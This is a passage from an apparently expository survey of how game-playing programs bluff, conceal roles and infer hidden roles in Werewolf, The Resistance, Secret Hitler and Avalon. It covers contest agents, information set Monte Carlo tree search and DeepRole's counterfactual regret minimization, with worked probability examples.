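All these methods leave open whether the werewolves' side should make false claims at all. *Human-Side Strategies in the Werewolf Game Against the Stealth Werewolf Strategy* (Bi and Tanaka, 2016) studied a strategy that avoids them, in which a werewolf claims no special role and behaves like an ordinary villager. Werewolves cannot do better than this in a game without special roles. When the game includes special roles, villagers can exploit the strategy, according to Eger and Martens's summary of the analysis.

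The five-player game gives an idea of how. Suppose that neither the werewolf nor the possessed ever makes a claim, and that everyone knows this. Whoever claims to be the seer must then be the seer. The seer finds the werewolf on the first night with probability 1/4, and the village votes it out. Otherwise the seer has cleared one player, the werewolf is among the other three, and the seer can name one of them at random. If the villagers follow the seer, the chance of catching the werewolf on the first day is

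1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2,

compared with 1/5 for a random vote.

A false seer claim can be useful even if nobody fully believes it, because it stops the village from trusting the real seer. The benefit depends on a team-mate, such as the possessed, taking the risk of making the claim.

### Villagers who lie or volunteer to die

Villagers can also deceive, but contest programmers made little use of this. Ito and Grimbergen looked for tactics that people used and programs did not. In 29 of 50 human games, a player was willing to be voted out, accepting the idea in 22 games and asking for it in seven. Only 170 of 100,000 games from the 2017 contest contained such an offer, all from one program that made it only as the bodyguard, sometimes late in the game. In Ito and Grimbergen's simulator, a bodyguard who made the offer late lowered the village's chance of winning.

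The human version makes more sense. Early in the game, the village often has to vote almost at random among players who have not claimed a role, and it may eliminate its bodyguard or medium by accident. An ordinary villager can protect them by volunteering to be voted out instead, which involves no lie.

Ito and Grimbergen added this tactic to UDON, a past winner of the AIWolf contest. They ran 1,000 games among copies of UDON in which one copy was always a villager, and another 1,000 in which that villager volunteered on the first day if the seer had not yet found a werewolf. The village's win rate rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, a difference of nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. They did not test how well the tactic would work if werewolves made the same offer to look harmless.

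In the other tactic, a villager falsely claims to be the seer at the start of the first day, and the real seer also makes the claim. The werewolves know that the false claimant is not one of them, so they assume it is the possessed and see no need for a werewolf to claim the role too. The villager then withdraws the claim, which leaves the village with one trusted seer.

In 500 games the village won 79.6% of the time, almost the same as without the tactic. Ito and Grimbergen saw from the games that the tactic did keep the werewolves from posing as the seer, but this also deprived the village of false claims that had been helping it find them. When three players claim to be the seer, they are usually the seer, a werewolf and the possessed, so a random vote among them picks a werewolf one time in three. If the werewolves keep quiet, three of them are hidden among the 14 players other than the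 seer, and a random vote picks one only 21% of the time.

### Why no lie stays best for long

No single way of lying seems to have been best. In *Analysis of Strategic Evolution Structure of 5-player Werewolf Based on Simulation*, Takeda and Toriumi (2021) found from contest logs that later agents were stronger than earlier ones. But when they simulated the repeated evolution of strategies in the five-player game, no strategy came to dominate, and the strategies kept changing periodically. Takeda and Toriumi (2019) had also found no dominant strategy in a first version of the simulation, described in *Simulation of Strategic Evolution in 5-player Werewolf*.

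Smaller games behave similarly. *進化シミュレーションを用いた３人人狼の分析* ("An analysis of three-player Werewolf using evolutionary simulation"; Osawa, Wang and Satoh, 2017) found that lying became dominant for a time but that the game had no stable solution. In *Analysis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by 3 Players Considering Voting Behaviour* (Tamai, 2019), players chose their votes by anticipating others' votes, and the same strategy recurred at regular intervals.

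The progress in the contests does not contradict these simulations. Entrants could study the finalists' published code, and they needed only a strategy that beat the previous year's agents. Some of the improvement probably also came from fewer programming errors and better estimates of roles, which would help against any opponent.

The five-player example from the contest language illustrates the cycle. The seer (agent 1) reports that agent 2 is human, the possessed (agent 5) poses as the seer and accuses agent 3, and the werewolf (agent 4) keeps quiet. How much this lie protects agent 4 depends on what agent 2, a villager, expects the werewolves' side to do. The table treats all deals still possible from agent 2's point of view as equally likely.

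| Situation | Agent 2's probability that agent 4 is the werewolf |
|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken | 1/4 |
| Agent 5 lies, and either the werewolf or the possessed might pose as the seer | 1/5 |
| Agent 5 lies, and agent 2 knows that only the possessed does this | 1/3 |
| Agent 5 lies, and agent 2 also knows that the possessed always reports a werewolf | 1/2 |
| Agent 5 keeps quiet, and agent 2 trusts any seer claim | 1/3 |

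If agent 2 knows that only the possessed poses as the seer, it can infer that neither claimant is the werewolf. If it also knows that the possessed always reports a werewolf, then agent 1, who reported a human, must be the real seer. That leaves only agents 3 and 4 as suspects. A fully predictable lie therefore leaves the werewolf worse off than silence would, because it removes the possessed from the list of suspects.

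Villagers who learn this pattern stop voting for players who claim to be the seer, so the werewolf can safely make the claim itself. Once enough werewolves do this, villagers have reason to vote for claimants again, and the werewolf does better to leave the claim to the possessed. In the contest, these changes could happen within a single set of 100 games. An agent can choose between the lies at random to avoid being predictable, but it then wins less often against opponents who have not yet adapted than it would with a well-chosen lie.

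## Bluffing that emerges from tree search

AIWolf programmers guided their agents' lying with rules for when to lie, records of human games or models of the listeners. Peter Cowling, Edward Powley and Daniel Whitehouse, at the universities of Bradford and York, gave their programs only the rules of the game. The programs chose moves by simulating many possible continuations, so they would bluff only if bluffing won more of the simulated games. The main test with hidden roles was The Resistance played without talking, in which a spy can conceal its role or bluff but cannot lie.

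### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating thousands of games from the current position. The program stores the positions it has explored in a tree, along with the number of visits and the average result for each move. In each simulation, it follows the tree down, adds one new position, plays the rest of the game at random, and updates the record of each move it followed. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

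Within the tree, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

average result + k √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and k sets how much the program explores. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, set k to 0.7. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A move that won 60% of its 90 trials scores 0.76, and a move that won half of its ten trials scores 0.98, so the program tries the second move next.

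The program chooses each player's moves in this way, using that player's own results, so the tree contains a prediction of how the opponents will respond.

### Searching without knowing the position

A player in a hidden-role game doesn't know the current position, so a program has no single position to search from. The simplest solution is determinization. The program guesses all the hidden information, searches as if everyone could see it, repeats this for many guesses, and picks the move that does best overall. Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB reached the level of human experts at bridge this way. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig nevertheless dismissed the method as "averaging over clairvoyance", because a player who can see everything has no reason to gather information or hide it.

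Clairvoyance also distorts ordinary decisions, through an error called strategy fusion. In an example from Cowling and colleagues, a lone player can either take a certain reward or gamble on which of two equally likely states the game is in. A right guess gains as much as a wrong guess loses, so the gamble is worth nothing on average. Within any one determinization, however, the state is visible, so the program always picks the right guess and rates the gamble above the certain reward.

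Information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS) avoids the error by building one tree over information sets, in place of a separate tree for each guess. Each simulated game has four steps:

1. The program draws a determinization at random from those that fit what the searching player knows.
2. It follows the tree downwards, considering only moves that are legal in that determinization.
3. It adds one new node and plays the rest of the game at random.
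4. It records the result at every node it passed through.

All the determinizations share these nodes, so in the guessing game each guess has wins from one state and losses from the other, and the gamble has an average value of zero.

An opponent's legal moves can differ between determinizations, because they may depend on cards the program cannot see. The program therefore replaces N in the formula with the number of times the move was available. Otherwise, a rarely available move would seem underexplored whenever it appeared, and the program would try it too often.

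The one tree in this single-observer version still gives each opponent's secret move its own branch, so the searcher's simulated replies can wrongly depend on a card the searcher would never see. The multiple-observer version avoids this by keeping a separate tree for each player. Every simulated game moves down all the trees at once. The player whose turn it is chooses from their own tree, and the others follow the branch for what they observed. After a mission in The Resistance, for example, the other players' trees branch only on the number of fail cards.

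In his doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, Whitehouse (2014) split the trees further for hidden-role games. Each player has one tree for every role they might hold, so simulated spies and loyal players can learn different strategies.

### Why a searching spy sees no reason to hide

Even with multiple trees, every determinization comes from the searcher's own information set. When the searcher is a spy, it is a spy in every simulated game, so the simulated opponents learn the best responses to a player who is always a spy. They are never told the searcher's role, but their trees contain no games in which trusting it would have been right.

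Suppose that A and B are spies, C, D and E are loyal, and the first mission consists of A and C. A has to play success or fail. Because spies know each other, A knows everyone's role, and A's program uses these roles in all its simulations. The simulated C, D and E learn to vote against any team that includes A or B, whichever card A plays now. A success card therefore gives the Resistance a point and gains A nothing later, while a fail card gives the spies one of the three failures they need. A plays fail, and C, the only other player on the mission, knows at once that A is a spy.

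More computing time can make this problem worse. Whitehouse found an example in a version of noughts and crosses on a four-by-four board in which neither player sees the other's marks. With more than 1.5 seconds per move, the ISMCTS players grew weaker relative to a player that used plain determinization. Their search was deep enough to show that every move would lose to an opponent who knew where their marks were, so they rated all moves equally bad and chose among them at random.

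### Worlds in which the spy is loyal

Whitehouse's remedy was to include self-determinizations, which are worlds that the searcher knows to be false but an opponent still considers possible. In the example there are ten possible pairs of spies, and A is loyal in six of them. When the simulations cover all ten, the simulated C, D and E can no longer reject A automatically, because they would lose games in which A is on their side. A can now get onto a later mission by playing a success card.

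The size of this benefit depends on what the others expect. Suppose they think that each spy on the first mission sabotages it half the time. The probability they give to A being a spy then changes as follows:

| Observer | Before the mission | After one fail card | After no fail cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, who was on the mission | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| D or E, who were not | 50% | 60% | 38% |

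Playing success is a bluff in this case, since it makes all three loyal players more confident in a false belief.

Whitehouse's program keeps A's decision tree separate. Simulations in which A has another role update the opponents' trees but not the decision tree. If the program instead searched all ten worlds and ignored which one is real, A would plan as though it were going to forget its own role after the current move.

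That makes many simulations useless for choosing A's own move. At the start of the game, only one in ten of the equally weighted worlds has the real pair of spies. Adding more simulations of the real world would improve A's planning, but it would also teach the simulated opponents that A is usually a spy, so A's secret would leak back into their trees. Whitehouse tried four compromises:

- The pure method draws all its worlds from what an outside observer would believe.
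- The split method first searches those worlds and then searches only the real one, keeping the trees from the first stage.
- The two-step method does the same but freezes the opponents' trees in the second stage, to stop the leak.
- The bluffing method searches like the split method but has a special rule for choosing the final move.

Under that special rule, the searcher takes the best move in the real world and any other move whose average result is less than one standard deviation worse, using the smaller of the two moves' standard deviations. From these, it plays the move with the most visits across all the roles it might have had.

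This rule allows a spy to pass up a card with a much higher simulated win rate. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the spy wins 60% of simulations after playing sabotage but only 30% after playing success. The standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.46, so the gap of 0.30 is small enough for the success card to qualify. That card will probably also have the most visits, because a loyal player has no other card to play. The rule therefore makes the spy play as it usually would in another role, which is concealment more than bluffing.

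Leaks of this kind also affect games without traitors. For a cooperative card game, *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) proposes a different remedy, which is to redraw the hidden information.

### Inferring roles from the search

Hiding a role is useful only if the other players draw conclusions from what they see. Basic ISMCTS includes no such inference, so it gives equal weight to every role assignment that the rules still allow. Whitehouse added inference by reusing statistics from the search.

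While searching, the program counts how often each role assignment leads to each move. When an opponent then makes one of those moves in the real game, the counts show which assignments tend to produce it. The program updates its belief in assignment d by the rule

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × share of d,

where "share of d" is the fraction of visits to the observed move that came from assignment d, and w is the fraction of all simulations that passed through the move.

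For example, suppose D gives each of the six possible pairs of spies a probability of 1/6, and A then proposes a team. If 5,000 of D's 20,000 simulations included that proposal, w is 0.25. If A and B were the spies in 2,000 of those 5,000, their share is 40%, and D's belief in that pair rises from 16.7% to 22.5%.

The weight w keeps the program from drawing conclusions from only a few simulations. It also means that a move the search rarely predicted hardly affects the program's beliefs, even if only a spy would have made it.

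A spy that uses self-determinizations keeps two sets of beliefs. One is its own, which is certain about the roles from the start. The other is that of an outsider who sees no role cards, and it supplies the worlds in which the spy pretends to have another role. The program updates the outsider's beliefs from a combination of all the spy's trees, because using the real decision tree alone would reveal the spy's role.

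### Results in The Resistance

Whitehouse ran 1,000 five-player games for each combination of methods, with 100 games for each possible pair of spies. Both spies used one method and all three loyal players used another. Every player ran 20,000 simulations per decision, except spies with self-determinizations, who ran 40,000.

| Spies' method | Loyal players infer roles | Spies win |
|---|---|---|
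| Real world only | No | 71.7% |
| Real world only | Yes | 5.3% |
| Pure | Yes | 10.2% |
| Split | Yes | 11.9% |
| Two-step | Yes | 9.0% |
| Bluffing | Yes | 37.0% |

Inference cut the naive spies' win rate by 66 points. Conditions were unusually favourable for it, because the spies chose their moves with much the same search that the loyal players used to predict them. Whitehouse did not test whether inference worked equally well against human spies.

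Self-determinizations roughly doubled the naive spies' win rate, with no significant difference between the pure, split and two-step methods. The bluffing method recovered about half of the win rate the spies had lost to inference, but only with its special rule for choosing moves. At this number of simulations, search alone accounted for only a small part of the spies' success in hiding.

In a second experiment, Whitehouse varied how the split spy divided its 40,000 simulations. The spy won 7.2% of its games with no self-determinizations, so the larger number of simulations cannot explain much of the improvement in the table. The win rate stayed between 13% and 14% when 15,000 to 35,000 of the simulations were self-determinizations, and fell to 10.2% when all 40,000 were. Whitehouse concluded that about 5,000 simulations of the real world were enough to plan the spy's own moves.

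Which spy was strongest depended on the number of simulations. Whitehouse gave both teams between 200 and 2 million per decision. With very few, the bluffing spy did slightly worse than the naive and split spies. Between 5,000 and 200,000 it was by far the strongest, but with very large numbers the split spy overtook it. The split spy's success is the best evidence that bluffing can emerge from search, because it has no rule for looking loyal. The search also required a lot of computation, with a million simulations taking about ten seconds per decision on a desktop computer and using around a gigabyte of memory.

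The naive spy also improved beyond 50,000 simulations, though more slowly. Whitehouse suggested that its search evaluated the game as lost and it began to play at random, which incidentally made its role harder to infer.

Over 250 games, Whitehouse also tracked the probability that the loyal players assigned to the real pair of spies. With inference and naive spies, this probability usually rose steeply and very rarely fell below its starting value. Much of the early rise came before anyone had played a mission card. In this version of the game, the fifth proposed team goes ahead without a vote. The players almost always rejected the first four teams for the opening mission, and each proposal and vote gave the loyal players more evidence.

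The probability was typically lower when the spies used the bluffing method. After the first mission, no loyal player was ever certain who the spies were, as a loyal player would have been if both spies had gone on the mission and sabotaged it. The spies also won many games on the last mission, which they had never done without bluffing.

Cowling, Whitehouse and Powley presented the approach at a 2015 games conference in *Emergent Bluffing and Inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

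### Saboteur and Scotland Yard

The Resistance suits this method because it has few possible role assignments and few moves at each turn. The card game Saboteur has similar roles but many more moves. Its diggers build a tunnel towards gold, while the saboteurs, who do not know one another, try to stop them. Players also hold hidden cards. Whitehouse left these out of the inference because they change faster than anyone can work them out.

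One player with inference joined four players without it. It won 54.9% of 1,000 games, whereas an equally strong player would be expected to win 50%. The effect was small partly because the simulations were split among many available moves, which kept w low and made beliefs change slowly. Whitehouse did not test self-determinizations in Saboteur because opponents gained so little from inference that there was hardly any advantage to counteract.

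In Scotland Yard, the secret is the location of Mr X, a fugitive who moves around a map of London and shows himself only on certain turns. The detectives see which kind of transport he takes. A naive Mr X won 21.8% of games against detectives who did not infer his location and 14.3% against detectives who did. The pure and split methods raised the latter figure to 20.2% and 19.2%, but the two-step and bluffing methods did not help.

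The bluffing rule probably failed here because Mr X gains less from misleading the detectives about his location than from having many possible locations. The rule can also make him give up a better move. Whitehouse noted that other researchers had improved Mr X more directly, by favouring moves that increased the number of places he might be.

### Secret Hitler

In *Competing in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Reinhardt (2020) applied the single-observer version of ISMCTS to Secret Hitler, a board game for five to ten players. The players are divided into a Liberal majority and a Fascist minority that includes Hitler. The ordinary Fascists know who their teammates are. Hitler knows this only in games of five or six players, and the Liberals never do.

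Each round, one player is President and nominates another as Chancellor. Everyone votes openly. If the nomination passes, the President draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and hands the other two to the Chancellor, who enacts one and secretly discards the other. After three failed votes in a row, the top card of the deck takes effect. Some Fascist policies let the President execute a player. The Liberals win if five Liberal policies are enacted or Hitler is killed. The Fascists win if six Fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler becomes Chancellor once three are in place.

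A Fascist policy in Secret Hitler may only reflect the draw, so players can blame it on the deck. They have no such excuse in The Resistance, where a fail card proves that a spy was on the mission. The Secret Hitler deck starts with 11 Fascist and six Liberal cards, so the first President has a 24% chance of drawing three Fascist cards and having to pass two of them on.

Reinhardt's agent drew 10,000 determinizations per decision, each a guess at both the roles and the order of the deck. With five players, there are about 250,000 combinations at the start. The agent excluded role assignments that the rules had made impossible, but it inferred nothing from how players voted or which policies they enacted. It also lacked self-determinizations, so it had the same obstacle to bluffing as Whitehouse's naive spy.

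Its opponents were copies of itself and two simple programs. The Random agent chose random legal moves. The Selfish agent did too, except that it enacted its own side's policies and discarded the other side's whenever it could. Reinhardt ran 10,108 games with random numbers of players, agents and roles.

| Agent | All roles | Liberal | Fascist | Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMCTS | 47.1% | 28.7% | 77.3% | 69.7% |
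| Selfish | 47.7% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Random | 41.7% | 23.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

ISMCTS took up to 20 seconds per move and did no better overall than the Selfish agent, which decided almost instantly. In these games it clearly beat only the Random agent, though Reinhardt still saw potential for it to beat rule-based agents.

As Hitler, the tree-search agent did much worse than the Selfish agent. Reinhardt suggested that it avoided Fascist policies because they might lead to its execution, perhaps by a careless team-mate, but did not confirm this. It also did worse than the Random agent in that role, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

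The Hitler results also show how little these games tested deception. Hitler usually needs to look Liberal to be elected Chancellor, yet the Selfish agent did best in the role while enacting Fascist policies at every opportunity. This didn't give it away because none of the agents used past moves to infer roles. Hitler's election ended 48% of all games, and the Fascists won 73% overall. Naive spies in The Resistance had won a similar share, 72%, against players who made no inferences.

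Reinhardt expected the Selfish agent to do worse against people, who would notice its choices. The agents also could not talk, although the game gives players a lot to explain. In one sample game, an ISMCTS agent playing Hitler was President and drew two Fascist cards and one Liberal card. It discarded a Fascist card, which let the Chancellor choose between a Fascist and a Liberal card. Reinhardt observed that many people would have discarded the Liberal card and claimed to have drawn three Fascist ones.

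## How DeepRole plays Avalon

Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole to play five-player Avalon. It uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method from poker research, to compute simultaneously how each player would act in every role they might hold. A spy's calculation therefore always includes what the same player would do if loyal. Whitehouse's tree search gave a spy no reason to hide their role until Whitehouse added worlds that the spy knew to be false, but DeepRole doesn't need this addition. Neural networks estimate how the game will end, so the calculation can stop after a few moves.

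### Regret and regret matching

CFR plays a game against itself many times and keeps a running total, called regret, for each action. An action's regret is how much more the player would have won by always taking it, if the other players had not changed how they played. Regret matching then sets the next strategy by giving each action a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. If no action has a positive regret, the player chooses at random.

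In an invented example, a spy on a mission can play success or fail, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Iteration | Chance of playing fail | Value of fail | Value of success | Value of the strategy | Total regret for fail | Total regret for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 100% | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 60% | | | | | |

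In the first iteration, the spy chooses at random and fail does better, so in the second the spy always plays fail. By then the other players' strategies have also changed, and they reject teams that include anyone from a failed mission, so fail is worth only −0.4. Success would have been worth 0.5 more, which raises its total regret from −0.3 to 0.2. Fail's total regret stays at 0.3, so in the third iteration the spy plays fail with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

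The strategy may keep swinging back and forth like this, so the program uses the average of the strategies from all iterations, which is much steadier.

DeepRole uses a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero after every iteration:

new regret = max(old regret + value of the action − value of the strategy, 0).

In the example, the regret for success would be 0 after the first iteration and 0.5 after the second. The spy would then play success 62.5% of the time in the third iteration, compared with 40% under the original method. The program can therefore return to an action as soon as conditions favour it, even if that action did badly early on. The formula in Serrino and colleagues' main text resets only the final total, but their pseudocode resets the total after each iteration, as CFR+ requires. The program also leaves the earliest iterations out of the average and gives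 later ones steadily more weight.

### Counterfactual value

A game of Avalon contains many decisions, and a card played on the first mission affects who goes on the third. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, found a way to treat the decisions separately. They proved that a player's average regret for the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. A program can therefore reduce each of these on its own, as long as it measures them in counterfactual values. The counterfactual value of an information set I is

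the sum, over every situation h in I, of π₋ᵢ(h) × the expected payoff from h.

Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to h, assuming player i always makes the choices needed to reach it.

Suppose a spy plays success on the first mission only 10% of the time. When it does, the others put it on the second mission with probability 20%, and the expected payoff from there is 0.5. The counterfactual value of the spy's decision on the second mission excludes the spy's own 10%, so it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Including the 10% would reduce the value to 0.01, and the program would learn very slowly how to use trust that it rarely tries to gain.

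### What the convergence proof covers

The proof that CFR leads to an equilibrium applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If each player's average regret is below ε, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. Under regret matching, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues used the method to solve a simplified version of two-player limit poker with about 1.6 × 10^12 game states, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

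Avalon has five players, and Serrino and colleagues note that CFR does not necessarily reach an equilibrium in games with more than two. Treating each team as a single player would not solve the problem, because the proof that CFR reaches an equilibrium assumes that players never forget anything they knew. A "player" made up of the whole Resistance would know who the spies are on Merlin's turn and forget on the next member's turn. MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* says that CFR plans a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent, but this is true only in two-player games.

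Carminati and colleagues later calculated the win rate that the Resistance can guarantee in Avalon when players can exchange private messages. The messages let the Resistance use cryptographic protocols to imitate a trusted mediator, who collects everyone's information and recommends moves. This reduces the game to a two-player contest between the mediator and the spies. With the best joint plan, the Resistance wins exactly two-thirds of five-player games with Merlin, but only three in ten without Merlin or any other special role. DeepRole's version has no messages, and without communication, finding the value of the best joint plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays practical for all such games as they grow.

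### What DeepRole took from DeepStack

CFR might still produce strong play without a guarantee, but Avalon is far too large for a program to run it on the whole game. Serrino and colleagues derived their lower bound of 10^56 information sets from the longest possible game alone, which has five rounds with five proposals each. A leader can propose ten different teams. Of the 32 ways in which five players can vote, 16 approve the team and 16 reject it. This gives

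(10 × 16)^25 ≈ 1.3 × 10^55

sequences of proposals and votes. Serrino and colleagues round this up to 10^56. The bound still holds, because the count leaves out the role cards, and including them brings the total back above 10^56. Chess has about 10^47 positions.

Poker researchers had usually handled large games by solving a smaller version that grouped similar situations together. This works in poker because a bet of 105 chips is much like a bet of 104. In Avalon, approving a team is very different from rejecting it, and nobody had yet developed a good way to group the game's situations.

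*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) offered an alternative to preparing a complete strategy in advance. Each time the program has to act, it runs CFR on the next few moves and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond them. In a study of 44,000 hands, it beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker, a game with more than 10^160 decision points.

A chess program can evaluate a position with a single number, but the value of a poker position depends on which hands the players are likely to hold, and that depends on how they would have played different hands up to that point. For each player, DeepStack's network therefore takes in a probability for every group of similar hands and returns a value for each group. The probabilities change with every iteration of CFR, so the program must query the network again each time.

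DeepRole applies the same method to Avalon, with role assignments in place of poker hands. The main obstacle was that players choose their mission cards in secret.

### Deducing the hidden cards

DeepStack searches a public tree, in which every branch is an event that both players see, such as a bet or a newly dealt card. It follows each public line of play once and computes the strategies for all possible hands together. This works in poker, but in Avalon the tree would include private moves, because players choose their mission cards secretly.

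Serrino and colleagues built their tree from what an outside observer would see. After a two-player mission, for example, it has separate branches for zero, one and two fail cards. The five players vote publicly and at the same time, so each pattern of votes has its own branch.

For each branch, the program then deduces the hidden cards, separately for every role that a player might have. Suppose that players 1 and 2 return one fail card:

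| If player 1 is | Player 1 must have played |
|---|---|
| Merlin or an ordinary Resistance member | Success, because the rules require it |
| A spy whose partner is not on the mission | Fail, because player 2 could only play success |
| A spy whose partner is player 2 | Either card |

In the first two cases, the result reveals the card, and the program can look up how likely its strategy was to play that card. The third case is ambiguous. Serrino and colleagues say their method works when the observations reveal the private actions, but they do not explain how DeepRole handles two spies who return one fail card.

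### The belief update

The program uses these probabilities to maintain a public belief, which is the belief of an observer who has seen no role cards. It covers all 60 role assignments: ten possible pairs of spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair, and three choices of Merlin among the other players. After a public history h, the belief in an assignment ρ is proportional to

b(ρ) × (1 − 1{h ⊢ ¬ρ}) × ∏ πᵢ(Iᵢ(h, ρ)).

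The first factor, b(ρ), is the initial belief, 1/60 for every assignment. The middle factor is 0 if ρ is impossible given the history, and 1 otherwise. The last factor multiplies, over the five players, the probability that each player i would have made the observed moves given what i would know under ρ. A player gets their own belief from the public one by discarding the assignments that contradict what they know.

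Suppose player 3, an ordinary Resistance member, sees players 1 and 2 return one fail card from the first mission. Of the six possible pairs of spies, the fail card rules out only the pair of players 4 and 5. If the other five pairs are equally likely, player 1 is a spy with probability 3/5.

That figure doesn't account for how spies play. Suppose each spy on a mission plays a fail card with probability 0.8. The chance of exactly one fail card is then 0.8 if the mission has one spy, but 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if it has two, because two spies usually both play fail.

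| Spies | Belief before the mission | After ruling out the impossible pair | Probability of one fail card | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.32 | 9.1% |
| 1 and 4 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.8 | 22.7% |
| 1 and 5 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.8 | 22.7% |
| 2 and 4 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.8 | 22.7% |
| 2 and 5 | 16.7% | 20% | 0.8 | 22.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities in the fourth column add up to 3.52. The three pairs that include player 1 account for 1.92 of this, so player 1 is a spy with probability 1.92/3.52, or about 0.55.

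Votes and proposals enter the product in the same way. Suppose player 4 was not on the mission but voted for the team. If a spy has a 90% chance of approving a team that includes their partner, and a loyal player has a 60% chance of approving the same team, the vote raises the probability that player 4 is a spy from 45% to 56%.

The middle factor in the formula corrects an error that arises because the program calculates each player's probability separately, without checking that the cards together include a fail. If players 4 and 5 are the spies, players 1 and 2 are both loyal and certain to play success, so the product of their probabilities is 1, compared with 0.8 when there is a lone spy on the mission. Without the correction, player 3 would consider the one impossible pair the most likely, at 22%. Serrino and colleagues point out in their conference slides that poker programs do not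 need this step, since poker players see one another's actions.

### The 45 value networks

DeepRole looks ahead only as far as the next proposal. A leader can choose one of ten possible teams, and the players can vote in 16 ways that reject the team and 16 that approve it. An approved mission can return zero, one or two fail cards. This gives 10 × (16 + 16 × 3) = 640 public outcomes, and a neural network estimates the value of each one that does not end the game.

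The program has a separate network for each of the five proposals in a round, at each possible score. While the game is still going, each side has won at most two missions, so there are nine possible scores and 45 networks.

Each network receives only 65 numbers as input. Five identify the player making the proposal, and 60 represent the public belief. Earlier votes and missions affect the network's estimate only through the score and the belief. Each network has two hidden layers of 80 units, whereas DeepStack's main networks have seven layers of 500. One peer reviewer of the paper by Serrino and colleagues was surprised that such small networks were enough, but worried that the design would scale poorly because it needs so many of them.

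The networks have to supply a value for every information set that a player could be in when the game begins. There are 15 for each player:

| Player's role | What the player knows | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Resistance member | Only their own role | 1 |
| Merlin | Which two of the four others are spies | 6 |
| Assassin | Which of the four others is the second spy | 4 |
| Second spy | Which of the four others is the Assassin | 4 |

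A network estimates these values from the Resistance's probability of winning. Its last trained layer, the win-probability layer, gives this probability under each of the 60 assignments. Fixed arithmetic then turns the probabilities into values for all five players.

In one of Serrino and colleagues' examples, player 1 is Merlin, player 4 is a spy and player 5 is the Assassin. The belief in this assignment is 0.15, and the Resistance would win with probability 0.96. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the assignment adds 0.15 × (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.138 to the value for player 1 as a Merlin who sees players 4 and 5. It subtracts the same amount from the value for player 5 as an Assassin who sees player 4. The value for each information set is the sum of the contributions from all the assignments that fit it.

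DeepStack's network estimates the two players' values separately and then adjusts them so that they cancel out. The win-probability layer calculates all players' values from the same 60 probabilities, so the values of team-mates and opponents are exactly consistent without adjustment. When Serrino and colleagues replaced this layer with one like DeepStack's, the networks made larger errors on situations they had not seen and needed more training data.

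CFR uses counterfactual values, which leave out a player's own choices. The public belief combines all five players' choices into one number per assignment, so the networks return ordinary values weighted by the probability of each information set. To convert these to counterfactual values, the search divides each player's values by that player's own contribution to the probability, which it has recorded.

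### Training from the end of the game

The networks learned from solved examples, starting with the end of the game. When each side has won two missions and the players reach the fifth proposal, the game always ends before another proposal, so CFR can solve the situation without a network. The first network learned from these solutions, then supplied the values needed to solve the fourth proposal at the same score. The process repeated back to the game's opening proposal.

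Serrino and colleagues generated 120,000 situations for each of the 45 networks, or 5.4 million in total. They ran 1,500 iterations of CFR on each situation and left the first 500 out of the average. They set aside a tenth of the results for testing and trained on the rest. The work took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor.

The program generated these situations itself rather than taking them from human games or from complete games between copies of itself. For each one, it picked at random which missions had failed and found the pairs of spies that could have caused those failures. It assigned random probabilities to those pairs and, separately, to each player being Merlin, then picked a player to make the proposal. The networks therefore trained on many unusual beliefs, which should help when opponents play in unexpected ways.

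However, this procedure treats Merlin's identity as almost independent of who the spies are, while in a real game the two are closely connected. For example, when player 2 keeps rejecting teams that include player 4, player 2 is more likely to be Merlin if player 4 is a spy than if player 4 is loyal. The training examples did not include such connections, so the networks may be less accurate in games that have them.

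### Where deception enters

DeepRole's calculations reward only winning, with no separate credit for hiding a spy's role or deceiving other players. A spy's strategy still comes to hide the spy's role because the program computes the other players' beliefs from that same strategy.

For example, the table shows the probability player 3 assigns to player 1 being a spy after the mission by players 1 and 2, depending on how often spies play fail. Before the mission, that probability is 50%.

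| How often spies play fail | After no fail cards | After one fail card |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 64% |
| 50% | 38% | 60% |
| 80% | 24% | 55% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

If spies always play fail, a successful mission proves that both its members are loyal. A spy who played success would then gain player 3's complete trust, and could use it to get onto later missions. The regret for success rises, so CFR makes that card more likely. But as spies play success more often, the card removes less suspicion, and fail becomes more attractive again because it brings the spies a point at once. If the process settles, it often settles on a mixture of the two cards. If the mixture is 80% fail, for example, a spy who bluffs by playing success cuts player 3's suspicion from 50% to 24%.

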